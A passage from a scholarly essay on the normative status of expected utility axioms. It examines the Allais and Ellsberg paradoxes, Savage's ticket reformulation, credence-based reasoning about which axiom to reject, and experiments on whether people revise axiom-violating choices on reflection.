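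Allais proposed to look at the choices of people whom we have independent grounds for thinking rational. Their ends had to be mutually consistent and their means appropriate to those ends. He also required them to respect stochastic dominance, which means preferring one prospect to another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given target and a better chance of reaching some target. If people who meet these standards violate independence, rationality does not require independence. Guala finds the criterion too rigid because it assumes from the start that rational preferences form an ordering and respect stochastic dominance. It therefore allows counterexamples to independence but not to those two principles, and Allais gave no reason for protecting them.

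Under Savage's test, a person who has tentatively accepted a theory should study the cases where it seems to lead her astray and decide, on reflection, whether to keep her first impression or accept what the theory implies. The test does not depend on a fixed definition of rationality. If her preferences still conflict with the sure-thing principle after thorough deliberation, Savage held that she must abandon or modify the principle, because such a conflict is "intolerable in a normative theory". He applied the test to his own answers to Allais's choices and decided that his first answers had been an error.

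The outcome of this test may depend on what one has in mind while reflecting. Allais complained that Savage presented the counterexample without mentioning the general theory behind it, which made it look like an isolated slip. Guala thinks Allais had a point. We have few firm intuitions about whether a strange pattern of choices is rational, so we need some account of what might be rational about it. Guala concludes that a counterexample must come with at least a sketch of a rival theory that rests on some principle of rationality. He calls this procedure normative falsification.

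Guala distinguishes falsifying a theory from rejecting it. He holds that a sketch of a rival is enough to falsify a theory, so he dismisses Morgenstern's complaint that nobody could take Allais's refutation seriously until Allais had a theory to replace expected utility theory. Some thirty years passed before Mark Machina, John Quiggin and others worked out mathematically acceptable replacements.

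Even a sketch of a rival theory may be too much to demand. We can recognize that an argument's conclusion is absurd before we find the argument's flaw, and an absurd verdict likewise gives us some reason to think that one of its premises is false. A rival theory is more useful for deciding which premise to reject, because it identifies one we could do without.

### Ellsberg's procedure

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, started from Savage's test. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he described choices that fit no assignment of probabilities, using bets on balls drawn from urns with partly unknown contents. Zappia's *Daniel Ellsberg and the Validation of Normative Propositions* (2016) reconstructs Ellsberg's method, mainly from a doctoral thesis he completed in 1962 that was not published until 2001.

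Ellsberg was interested in decisions such as investments and military planning, where probabilities are hard to obtain. But if a general makes a strange choice, one can always argue about what he knew or was trying to achieve. In an urn problem, everyone knows the possible proportions and the prizes. According to Zappia, this simplicity minimizes doubts about auxiliary premises.

Ellsberg counted only deliberate decisions, made with plenty of time and with Savage's postulates in view. When people's choices conflicted with the postulates, he pointed this out and asked them to reconsider. A considerable number kept their choices, and he called them "unrepentant violators".

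He then looked for a rule to make sense of their choices. In the version he developed in the thesis, the agent keeps every probability distribution she finds reasonable and values an act by a weighted average of the best and worst expectations these distributions give it. Suppose a bet pays 1 unit if some event happens, and she thinks the event's probability could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. If she puts a weight of 0.3 on the best case, she values the bet at 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32. A bet against the event has a probability of winning between 0.4 and 0.8, so she values it at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. The two values add up to 0.84, whereas for an expected-utility maximizer they would have to add up to 1.

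The economist Jacob Marschak held that logic, not psychology, determines what behaviour is reasonable. Ellsberg agreed that logic settles whether a set of axioms is consistent. But whether careful people accept the axioms once they see their consequences is partly a question of fact, and Ellsberg admired Savage for exposing his own theory to such a test.

Ellsberg gathered his own evidence informally, questioning people at seminars and in private conversations under what he called "absolutely non-experimental conditions". Most of them were academics at Chicago, Harvard, Northwestern and Yale, or colleagues at RAND. Those who violated the axioms included Marschak and Savage. Howard Raiffa, another supporter of Savage's theory, held that violations show only that people need to learn the theory, and that they would comply once they had. Ellsberg's sample cannot show how common violations are,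 but it is well suited to answering Raiffa, because many of the subjects already knew the theory and some of them persisted in violating the axioms.

An expert can still persist in a mistake, so these choices do not prove that the axioms are wrong. Ellsberg concluded only that the axioms may be "eminently reasonable" without being "uniquely reasonable". If so, neither a person who obeys them nor a person who follows Ellsberg's rule is irrational.

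Mongin wants to revive this kind of testing in the laboratory. He proposes experiments that record subjects' reflective judgements as well as their choices, and that pay special attention to subjects whose judgements show them to be rational. He thinks a decision rule gains normative support if some of these subjects endorse it. But the selection of subjects may decide the result. If an experimenter treats obedience to independence as a sign of rationality, the subjects classed as rational will turn out to obey independence. Both sides would have to accept the criterion for choosing subjects.

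No laboratory can offer anyone a real choice over 10 billion lives. Meacham and Weisberg recommend a method, which they call modest, that also works for such cases. They would justify the norms of decision theory as philosophers justify claims in ethics, by considering each norm's pros and cons and how well it agrees with considered intuitions about cases. On this method, a judgement about one case counts for or against a norm but does not settle the matter alone.

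### When an axiom is to blame

To blame an axiom for an implausible verdict, one has to rule out the other premises and show that we should reject the axiom rather than the judgement that the verdict is wrong. Six conditions would together make a strong case against the axiom.

1. The verdict follows whatever utilities the agent has.
2. No defensible redescription of the outcomes removes the conflict.
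3. The probabilities are not in doubt, or the verdict follows whatever they are.
4. The judgement that the verdict is wrong survives reflection.
5. The axiom's support from elsewhere is weaker than the support for that judgement.
6. Some rule that drops the axiom does better overall.

Savage and Ellsberg both state the condition about reflection. Guala and Zappia require a rival theory, but only in outline, and the demand that the rival do better overall is an inference from their requirement. The comparison of support adapts Meacham and Weisberg's remark that the premises of a compelling argument are more plausible than its conclusion. They use it against an argument that degrees of belief should obey certain qualitative laws, because they think those laws are more plausible than the preference axioms from which the argument derives them. The conditions about utilities, redescription and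 probabilities are inferences from the logic of the theorem and of the counterexamples, and so is the combination of all six.

The gamble with 10 billion lives fails the condition about utilities, since one can refuse it without violating any axiom. Susan's choices between the lotteries over x, y and z meet the condition, because no utility function fits them. Allais's choices also meet it, because they imply two inequalities that contradict each other whatever the utilities are.

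In an intermediate case, the only utility functions that avoid the implausible verdict are unreasonable. Someone who thinks that the value of saving lives must be proportional to the number saved will say this about the gamble. The verdict then counts against the combination of the axioms and a view about which utility functions are reasonable. Someone less sure of that view than of the axioms should give up the view first.

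Redescription can protect the axioms in a similar way, by treating outcomes that look the same as different, for instance because one of them involves disappointment. Mongin and Baccelli (2020) discuss it in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* as a defence against both the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes. The condition is limited to defensible redescriptions because unrestricted redescription could reconcile any choice with the axioms. If no two options ever have an outcome in common, the sure-thing principle never applies, so nobody can violate it.

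People can doubt the probabilities in an example even when the example states them. A person who refuses the gamble may not believe that anyone could really offer her a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion people. Ellsberg's examples only partly specify the probabilities, but they avoid this difficulty because the choices he reports conflict with Savage's theory whatever the probabilities are. Susan's choices likewise conflict with the theorem whatever her utilities are.

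Reduction of compound lotteries needs separate treatment, because all six conditions could hold for independence even when reduction is the false premise. One solution is to count reduction as a fifth axiom and compare its support with that of the others. Another is to present the case as a table of states and outcomes, as Savage did, so that the sure-thing principle applies directly, without compound lotteries.

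A replacement rule should do better overall, because every decision rule has awkward consequences. A rule that permits Allais's choices, for example, may also let an agent accept a series of trades that is certain to leave her worse off. Avoiding one bad verdict is therefore a weak reason to give up an axiom if doing so leads to several new bad verdicts.

### The likeliest culprit among the axioms

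Suppose now that the utilities, the probabilities, the outcomes and reduction are all beyond doubt, and that the verdict is certainly wrong. At least one of the four axioms must then be false, and a simple calculation indicates which. Before considering the case, a person has a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.98 in each of three axioms and 0.80 in the fourth, and she treats their truth as independent. Her credence that all four hold is

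0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80 ≈ 0.75.

So even before she hears of any implausible verdict, she should think there is about one chance in four (0.247) that some axiom is false. When she learns that at least one is false, she divides her earlier probability that each axiom is false by 0.247. The weak axiom is then false with probability 0.20/0.247 ≈ 0.81, and each of the others with probability 0.02/0.247 ≈ 0.08. These figures add up to slightly more than 1 because more than one axiom may be false, which has a probability of about 0.05.

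Assuming that the axioms are probabilistically independent makes little difference to the ranking. If no two axioms could be false together, the probability that some axiom is false would be 0.26, and given that one is false, the probability that it is the weak one would be 0.77. If the strong axioms could be false only when the weak one was, the weak one would certainly be false if any axiom was.

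Which premises are in question matters much more. Suppose she also doubts the description of the outcomes and gives it a credence of only 0.70.

| Premise | Chance of being false beforehand | Afterwards, if only the axioms are in question | Afterwards, if the description is in question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak axiom | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Each strong axiom | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Description of outcomes | 0.30 | – | 0.63 |

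The description is now the premise most likely to be false, and the weak axiom is more likely true than false. If examining the possible redescriptions raises her credence in the original description to 0.99, the probability that the weak axiom is false goes back up to 0.79.

She should also check which axioms the verdict depends on. If it follows from the three strong axioms alone, rejecting it gives her no further reason to doubt the weak one, however doubtful that axiom already seemed. Each strong axiom's chance of being false then rises from 0.02 to 0.34, while the weak axiom's stays at 0.20.

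Finally, the starting credences must not already reflect the case. Someone who gives independence a credence of 0.80 instead of 0.98 only because of Allais's choices would count the same evidence twice if she then used those choices to lower it further.

### How far to trust a judgement about a case

The calculation assumed that the verdict is wrong. Defenders of the axioms often dispute this, because they trust a general principle more than a reaction to an example. Savage thought of his theory as extending logic to uncertainty, using principles as acceptable as those of logic itself. On this view, we should correct our preferences when they conflict with the axioms, just as we correct our first impression of a sum when we do the arithmetic and get a different answer. He and Milton Friedman also argued that the theory's standing as a maxim depends on whether people particularly concerned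 with such decisions would accept it as a guide to wise behaviour, not on how people in general behave.

This is partly right, especially for extreme cases. Few people have any feeling for the difference between a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-20-million chance. Yet if we go by the expected number of lives, that difference decides whether to take the gamble with 10 billion lives. An intuition that is the same for both probabilities can't be tracking everything that matters.

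On the other side, Paul Samuelson remarked in 1950, when he still opposed the theory, that it may be more rational to satisfy one's preferences and "let the axioms satisfy themselves". Ellsberg's change of mind illustrates why a principle's initial plausibility may be misleading. In 1954, he called independence the most plausible of the axioms and supposed that even people who broke it would admit on reflection that they shouldn't. By the end of the decade, he was looking for cases in which thoughtful people would break Savage's version of it and stand by their choices.

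An axiom applies to every possible set of prospects, and nobody considers them all before accepting it. People usually accept independence because of examples, such as the coin toss that gives them C on tails whatever they choose. If judgements about cases are good enough to support the axiom, its defenders cannot dismiss such judgements wholesale when they count against it. They can still argue that a particular judgement is unreliable, for instance because it involves numbers that nobody can grasp. The comparison with arithmetic is weaker than it looks, because we can check a sum independently, such as by counting, but have no similar way to check a preference.

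We therefore have to compare how well supported principles and judgements about cases are in each instance, since neither deserves priority in general. We can do this by treating the judgement as a further claim with its own credence. The person in the calculation starts with a credence of 0.753 that all four axioms hold. She then notices that they conflict with her judgement, so she must rule out the possibility that the axioms and the judgement are all true. If we again assume independence at the start, rescaling the remaining possibilities gives the following results.

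| Initial credence in the judgement | Judgement correct | All four axioms true | Weak axiom false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.62 |

With an initial credence of 0.60 in her judgement, she should keep the axioms and conclude that the judgement was probably mistaken. At 0.90, she should keep the judgement and give up the weak axiom. In the middle row, her credence in the judgement is 0.78, which is lower than her credence in any single axiom but higher than her credence of 0.753 in the conjunction of all four. She should then believe that some axiom is false, although she cannot yet be confident that it is the weak one.

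## The Allais choices, Savage's correction and what others do

The case against independence rests largely on two choices that Maurice Allais devised in 1952. They involve three prizes and stated probabilities, so nobody has to form a judgement about 10 billion lives or one chance in a million. The prizes are in old French francs, which Savage reckoned at 350 to the dollar (Heukelom 2014, *A history of the Allais paradox*). At that rate, 100 million francs was worth about $285,000 at the time.

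### Two choices that no utility function fits

The first choice is between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second is between Gambles 3 and 4. The table gives the probability of each prize.

| | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. In the first choice they can have a fortune for certain, and the chance of a larger one doesn't make up for even a small risk of getting nothing. In the second they will probably get nothing either way, and the chances of winning are almost the same, so they choose the gamble with the larger prize.

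Suppose that some utility function u fits these preferences. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 then means that

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

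The two results contradict each other, so there is no such function.

Supposing that the person is very cautious doesn't reconcile choosing Gambles 1 and 4 with expected utility theory. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(500) = 1, Gamble 1 is better than Gamble 2 only if u(100) is above 10/11, and Gamble 4 is better than Gamble 3 only if u(100) is below 10/11. An agent cautious enough to choose 1 should therefore also choose 3, and a bolder one should choose 2 and 4. The threshold is also very high. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, only someone who owned less than about ten francs (three cents) would take the sure 100 million, and she would also have to take Gamble 3.

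The theory also forbids choosing 2 and 3 together, but few people do. Mongin observes that those who violate the theory mostly do so in the same direction. If the violations were careless slips, equally likely in either choice, the two forbidden pairs should be about equally common.

### How independence comes in

To show that the Allais choices conflict with independence in particular, we need an auxiliary gamble L, which gives a 10/11 chance of 500 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Each of the four gambles can then be written as a mixture of two parts, with probabilities 0.11 and 0.89.

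| | With probability 0.11 | With probability 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 100 million | 100 million |
| Gamble 2 | L | 100 million |
| Gamble 3 | 100 million | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | L | nothing |

In Gamble 2, for example, the chance of 500 million is 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10, and the chance of nothing is 0.11 × 1/11 = 0.01, as before. Gambles 1 and 2 have the same right-hand part, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. By independence, anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must therefore prefer 100 million to L, and anyone who prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 must prefer L to 100 million. Nobody can strictly prefer each to the other, so a person who chooses 1 and 4 violates independence.

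This step uses both of the further assumptions mentioned earlier. Reduction is required because L is a lottery inside a lottery, and the step also assumes that Gamble 1 is equivalent to its two-part version.

Gamble 3 is an 11% chance of 100 million, and Gamble 4 is an 11% chance of L. One can therefore replace the choice between Gambles 1 and 2 with a direct choice between 100 million and L. Someone who takes the 100 million but prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 again violates independence. Economists call this the common ratio effect, and they call the pattern in Allais's original choices the common consequence effect. According to Mongin, experiments find clearly more common ratio violations than common consequence violations.

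### Paris, May 1952

France's national research centre, the CNRS, held a conference on risk in economics in Paris from 12 to 17 May 1952. Savage presented a draft of his axioms there, and Samuelson, by then a convert to expected utility theory, defended the independence axiom. Their main opponents were Allais, Pierre Massé and Massé's colleague Morlat, three Frenchmen who had trained as engineers.

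During a lunch break, Allais asked Savage to make two hypothetical choices between gambles. Savage picked Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, which violated his own theory. The choices do not appear in the record of the conference discussions. Allais wrote them up that summer in a memoir that the editor printed in the same volume, which led many readers to think he had presented them in a session. Mongin suggests that Allais turned to counterexamples because his more abstract arguments at the conference had persuaded no one.

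Morlat did present a counterexample during the discussions, and Mongin has recovered it.

| | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1 million francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0 |
| First choice, riskier option | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Second choice, safer option | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

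Morlat reported that many reasonable people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, because the two risks of death in the second choice seem much the same. Yet moving from the safer to the riskier option changes the same things by the same amounts in both choices. It adds one percentage point to the risk of death, takes one off the chance of 1,000 francs, and replaces a 50% chance of 2,000 francs with a 50% chance of a million. None of the options offers anything for certain, so a special preference for certainty cannot fully explain such choices.

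### What Allais wanted to prove

Mongin argues that Allais meant his choices as a normative argument, although psychologists and economists later treated them as evidence about how people actually behave. Most supporters of expected utility theory at the 1952 conference did not claim that it described real behaviour. Jacob Marschak thought it too rigid for that, and Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" as an explanation of what real people do. Only Milton Friedman discussed it at length as an empirical generalization. Allais would therefore have gained little by refuting a claim that nearly all his opponents had given up. He said that the problem lay in whether a rational man should behave as the theory prescribes, "and nowhere else".

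Heukelom, by contrast, reads Allais as treating every axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute directly, and Savage as content with general characterizations. Mongin's reading fits the conference proceedings better. But the two readings may be closer than they seem, because Allais's criterion relied on empirical observations of rational people to reach a conclusion about rationality.

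Allais gave two reasons for choosing Gambles 1 and 4. The first is that a very prudent person may value the certainty of a large gain, which only Gamble 1 offers. When neither gamble offers certainty, the same person can take more risk and choose by expected winnings, which are 50 million francs for Gamble 4 and 11 million for Gamble 3. The second is that the chances in a gamble may complement one another. An 11% chance of 100 million completes a guarantee when the other 89% also brings 100 million, but not when it brings nothing. Independence requires the agent to value that chance the same way in both cases.

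Mongin distinguishes two conclusions that these reasons might support. The weaker is that a rational person may violate the theory, and the stronger is that a rational person must sometimes do so. Economists usually understand rationality as consistency, which neither requires nor forbids giving extra weight to certainty. The reasons are therefore enough for the weaker conclusion, provided that consistency doesn't include the independence axiom.

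Mongin supports the stronger conclusion by taking Allais's rational man to be someone who follows general rules of conduct that he is prepared to answer for. If his rule permits only Gambles 1 and 4, he would be inconsistent to choose anything else. But this makes the other choices irrational only for people who have adopted the rule. Someone who has adopted independence as her rule would be just as inconsistent if she chose Gambles 1 and 4.

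### Savage's hundred tickets

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage admitted to his choices and said he still felt drawn to them. But he had since found another way to look at the problem. He imagined a lottery with 100 tickets and replaced the francs with dollars.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
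| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, Savage gets the same amount from either gamble in each choice. He therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where the two choices are identical. In each, he had to decide whether to give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the $500,000, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. It seemed to him that by switching he had "corrected an error".

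Savage compared himself to a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling to the man. But he then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not pay $93.85 for a radio, and he realizes that ordering it would be a mistake.

Savage's table contains an assumption that Allais's choices do not. In 1972, Ole Hagen, who later edited a book on the paradox with Allais, pointed out that other arrangements of the tickets give the same probabilities. For instance, Gamble 4 could win on tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11:

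| | Tickets 1–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | nothing | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | nothing | $2,500,000 |

Crossing out the tickets on which the two gambles agree now leaves a choice quite different from the one between Gambles 1 and 2, so Mongin regards Savage's reasoning as specious.

That is too harsh, because Savage can reply that only the number of winning tickets should matter, not which ones win. If so, both versions of Gamble 4 are equally good, and anyone who prefers Gamble 3 to one of them must prefer it to the other. But a supporter of Allais can use the same premise. If she prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 in Hagen's arrangement, she must also prefer it in Savage's, and then she violates the sure-thing principle. Presenting the gambles as tickets supports Savage's argument only if people change their minds when they see them that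 way.

### What kind of error Savage corrected

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine how Savage changed his mind. They start from John Broome's complaint that many writers on rationality state what it requires without explaining how anyone could come to meet those requirements by reasoning. They reconstruct Savage's reflections in four stages.

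1. He brings along his original preferences for Gambles 1 and 4, which he formed immediately when Allais described the probabilities.
2. Looking at the tickets, he finds that he prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 on the assumption that one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up. On the assumption that none of them does, he is indifferent. He also believes that one of them may come up.
3. From these attitudes, he reasons that Gamble 3 is preferable to Gamble 4.
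4. He now has two contradictory preferences, and the original one disappears.

Only the third stage consists of reasoning. On Broome's account, reasoning can give a person new attitudes but cannot remove old ones, so the disappearance at the fourth stage has to happen by itself. Savage described something similar. When he considered preferences that ran in a circle side by side, he found that at least one was no longer a preference.

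Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage did reason his way to satisfying his axiom, and that Broome's complaint doesn't apply to him. But they can't find a mistake behind the preference he gave up. When he chose Gamble 4, he knew all the prizes and probabilities, he made no faulty inference, and his self-control didn't fail. The preference that replaced it also rested partly on his immediate reaction that he would rather have the $500,000 than the 10-to-1 chance.

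They trace the difference to how the problem looked to him each time. The difference between a 90% and an 89% chance of nothing seems small, while the difference between a 1% chance and no chance seems large, and each presentation draws attention to one of these comparisons. Likewise, $93.85 looks small to the car buyer next to $2,134.56 but not next to zero. Savage approved of the ticket presentation, which is understandable, because his whole theory consists of tables of states and outcomes. Someone else might go through the first three stages and find that the *new* preference fades, or that the old one returns as soon as she puts the table away.

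The sure-thing principle requires only that the two choices match, so the table doesn't determine which one to change. Savage started from his preference for $500,000 over the 10-to-1 chance and gave up Gamble 4. He could equally have started from his preference for Gamble 4, inferred that he would rather have the 10-to-1 chance, and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's best-known example raises a problem for subjective probabilities like the one Allais's raises for utilities. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and each of four bets pays the same prize if the ball is a colour that the bet covers.

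| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | prize | nothing | nothing |
| Bet on black | nothing | prize | nothing |
| Bet on red or yellow | prize | nothing | prize |
| Bet on black or yellow | nothing | prize | prize |

Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. In each case they choose the bet whose chances they know, which are 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. If they were maximizing expected utility, the first preference would mean that they think red is more probable than black. The second would mean that they think black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and so that black is more probable than red. The choices also directly violate the sure-thing principle. Within each pair, the two bets have the same outcome if the ball is yellow, which is nothing in the first pair and a prize in the second.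 Under the principle, changing that shared outcome shouldn't affect which bet is better.

Hagen's objection has no counterpart here. The colours are given in the problem, so nobody has to choose an arrangement of tickets before applying the principle. Reduction of compound lotteries isn't involved either.

Reflection, Savage's own test, restored his confidence in the sure-thing principle in Allais's case but didn't clearly do so in Ellsberg's. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, examined Savage's letters from the early 1960s. Savage never denied in them that he deliberately violated his axioms when he faced Ellsberg's urns, even in private letters to his ally Bruno de Finetti. He was willing to consider revising the axioms if his critics could offer a formally detailed alternative, but neither Ellsberg nor the economist William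 Fellner could.

### Showing people the conflict

Researchers can test whether other people would follow Savage. Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952 and analysed about a hundred of the replies. He reported in 1979 that 46% of respondents had violated the theory in the choices between Gambles 1 to 4, but he had not asked them to reconsider. From the late 1960s, several researchers tried to get people to reflect on their choices, and Mongin reviews their work.

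Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) had 38 business people choose between investments whose returns depended on which of 100 balls was drawn, so the problem had the form of Savage's table. About 40% still made choices of Allais's kind at first. MacCrimmon then showed them two written answers, supposedly from other participants, and asked which they accepted and why. One defended the choices that fit the theory, and the other defended Allais's. After repeating this with small variations, he interviewed the participants, and their views shifted towards the theory. He didn't report how many of those who shifted had brought their choices into line with the reasons they accepted. They may also have deferred to him, since it is easy to mistake an explanation of a principle for advice to follow it.

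Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) therefore replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Of their 29 participants, 17 (59%) made the Allais choices in the first round and then read an argument for Savage's view by a fictional Dr S. The other 12, whose choices fit the theory, read an argument for Allais's view by a fictional Dr A. Dietrich and colleagues report that most people in both groups stuck to their choices and that Dr A was slightly more persuasive.

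Mongin gives 17 as the number who made the Allais choices in the *final* round. Both figures can be right if equal numbers switched in each direction. Dr A would then have persuaded a larger share of his readers, because he had fewer. With so few participants, the difference between the two doctors means little, but the study shows that most people can read a direct argument against their choices without changing them.

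In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky had 39 new participants rate the two arguments before making their choices rather than after. The ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, but the choices clearly fit expected utility theory. Slovic and Tversky had no explanation for this, and Tversky soon gave up studying rationality in this way.

Herbert Moskowitz (1974) tested between 30 and 50 students and let them discuss the arguments with one another between two rounds of choices. Overall, their choices moved towards the theory, although a significant proportion of the students kept their Allais choices.

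MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson (1979) had only 19 participants but gave them many more problems. Instead of offering a second round, they asked the participants to rate general rules of conduct from 0 to 10. Some rules were versions of the axioms, and others conflicted with them, such as a rule of preferring certainty in some circumstances. In the common ratio problems, three people always chose in line with the theory, four did so only sometimes, and 12 clearly violated it. Those 12 rated the certainty rule notably higher than the rules based on the theory.

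In the results so far, people's choices agreed with their principles. But in problems like Allais's original choices, the ten people who always followed the theory also rated the certainty rule higher, on average, than the theory's own rules. MacCrimmon and Larsson published averages, which don't show how many individuals acted against principles they had endorsed.

### Asking for the axioms first

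The psychologists who followed mostly studied how people choose and left aside whether those choices were rational. Nielsen and Rehbeck returned to that question in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), where they call a violation of an axiom a mistake if the person would have avoided it had she known about it. They tested six axioms, including transitivity, independence and respect for stochastic dominance, with real payments of up to $30.

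Nielsen and Rehbeck first explained each axiom with coloured circles and asked participants whether they wanted a choice made for them by that rule. Under transitivity, for example, someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Some participants might agree to any rule an experimenter offers, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also included a reversed version of each axiom. Reversed transitivity would give that person C rather than A. About 85% of participants selected a given axiom, but only about 10% selected its reversed version. In the online appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60% of participants selected all six axioms. The percentages there fit a sample of 110 people.

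The participants then chose between lotteries. Those who had selected an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between their choices and an axiom they had selected, and let them change the choices, drop the axiom, do some of both or change nothing.

| Response to a conflict | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the axiom | 47% |
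| Dropped the axiom | 13% |
| Kept both the axiom and the choices | just over a third |

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. When people either changed their choices or dropped the axiom, but not both, they changed their choices nearly four times out of five. But people kept their original choices about as often as they corrected them, counting both the cases where they dropped the axiom and those where they changed nothing. The results also combine six axioms. People may be more likely to correct a violation of stochastic dominance than one of independence, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often people would correct Allais's choices.

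In a shorter online experiment on independence alone, Nielsen and Rehbeck gave participants a test of whether they stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. People with lower scores were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom. If revising were a sign of careful thought, we would expect people with higher scores to do it more. Nielsen and Rehbeck regard this analysis as only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that those who revised understood the problem better than those who didn't.

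Newer work builds on this procedure. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* takes up the issue that divided Savage and Hagen, with an experiment on whether people's readiness to treat their choices as mistakes depends on how clearly they can see which outcomes of the two lotteries occur together. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have tried to distinguish mistakes from deliberate violations.

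### What the shares can show

Dietrich and colleagues report that the economist Itzhak Gilboa defines behaviour as rational for a person if she doesn't wish to change it after hearing the analysis explained. On this definition, Savage's first answers were irrational for him but rational for most of the people who read Dr S. The shares in such experiments then measure how many people are irrational by their own standards.

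They don't show whether those people's standards are the right ones. Nobody gives up a rule of logic because most students get it wrong, even if the students persist after an explanation, and Savage could say the same of the sure-thing principle. But Mongin points out that Allais's conclusion doesn't need a majority, since it is enough if *some* rational people in *some* situations have good reason to violate the theory. Those people are difficult to identify. Mongin proposes classifying participants by whether their final choices agree with the general rules they endorse, whichever rules those are.

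By that standard, the violations that participants left unresolved in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment would not count for either side, and most of the others would count in favour of the axioms. However, Mongin cites a 2017 doctoral thesis in which Vincent Eli selected rational participants in a similar way. More of them endorsed a rule of preferring certainty than one based on expected utility.

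The two experiments offered people different rules, which may explain some of the disagreement. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could accept independence, its deliberately unattractive opposite or various meaningless rules, but nothing like Allais's rule about certainty. Their answers show that people like independence better than no rule, but not that they would like it better than a serious rival. MacCrimmon and Larsson's ratings suggest that many would not.

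Experimenters should also let people reconsider choices that *fit* the theory. If violators answered both of Allais's questions again at random, half of them would then obey the theory, because two of the four possible pairs of answers are consistent with it. Slovic and Tversky avoided this problem by challenging both those who violated the theory and those who obeyed it.

In the experiments, some people still violate independence after they understand what it requires. Others change their choices on reflection, as Savage and many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did. One condition for blaming an axiom was that the judgement against its verdict should survive reflection. Since the judgement behind Allais's choices survives only in some people, the evidence better supports the view that violating independence is permissible than the view that it is ever required.

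The shares also don't show what the people who stand by Gambles 1 and 4 disagree with. If disappointment makes winning nothing worse for some of them in Gamble 2 than in Gamble 4, they may not have violated independence, even though their choices are counted as violations in the experiments.

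## Redescribing the outcomes or giving up independence

Someone who stands by her choice of Gambles 1 and 4 can defend it in two ways. She can keep independence and say that the table of prizes is incomplete because it omits the fact that winning nothing is worse after turning down a guaranteed fortune. Or she can accept the table as complete and reject independence.

### A worse way of winning nothing

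Suppose that winning nothing, 100 million francs and 500 million francs have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for her. Let d be the utility of winning nothing after turning down a sure 100 million, which can happen only if she takes Gamble 2. The expected utility of Gamble 2 is then

0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01d = 1.09 + 0.01d.

Gamble 1 is worth 1, so she should take it if d is below −9. The second choice involves no such regret, so Gamble 4 is worth 0.2 and Gamble 3 only 0.11. If d is below −9, she therefore maximizes expected utility by choosing Gambles 1 and 4.

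On these numbers, however, the regret has to be very strong, lowering her utility by more than nine times what 100 million francs would add. Weaker regret is enough if the larger prize is worth little more to her than the smaller one. If 500 million has a utility of 1.2, d only has to be below −1, and Gamble 4 still has a higher expected utility than Gamble 3 (0.12 versus 0.11).

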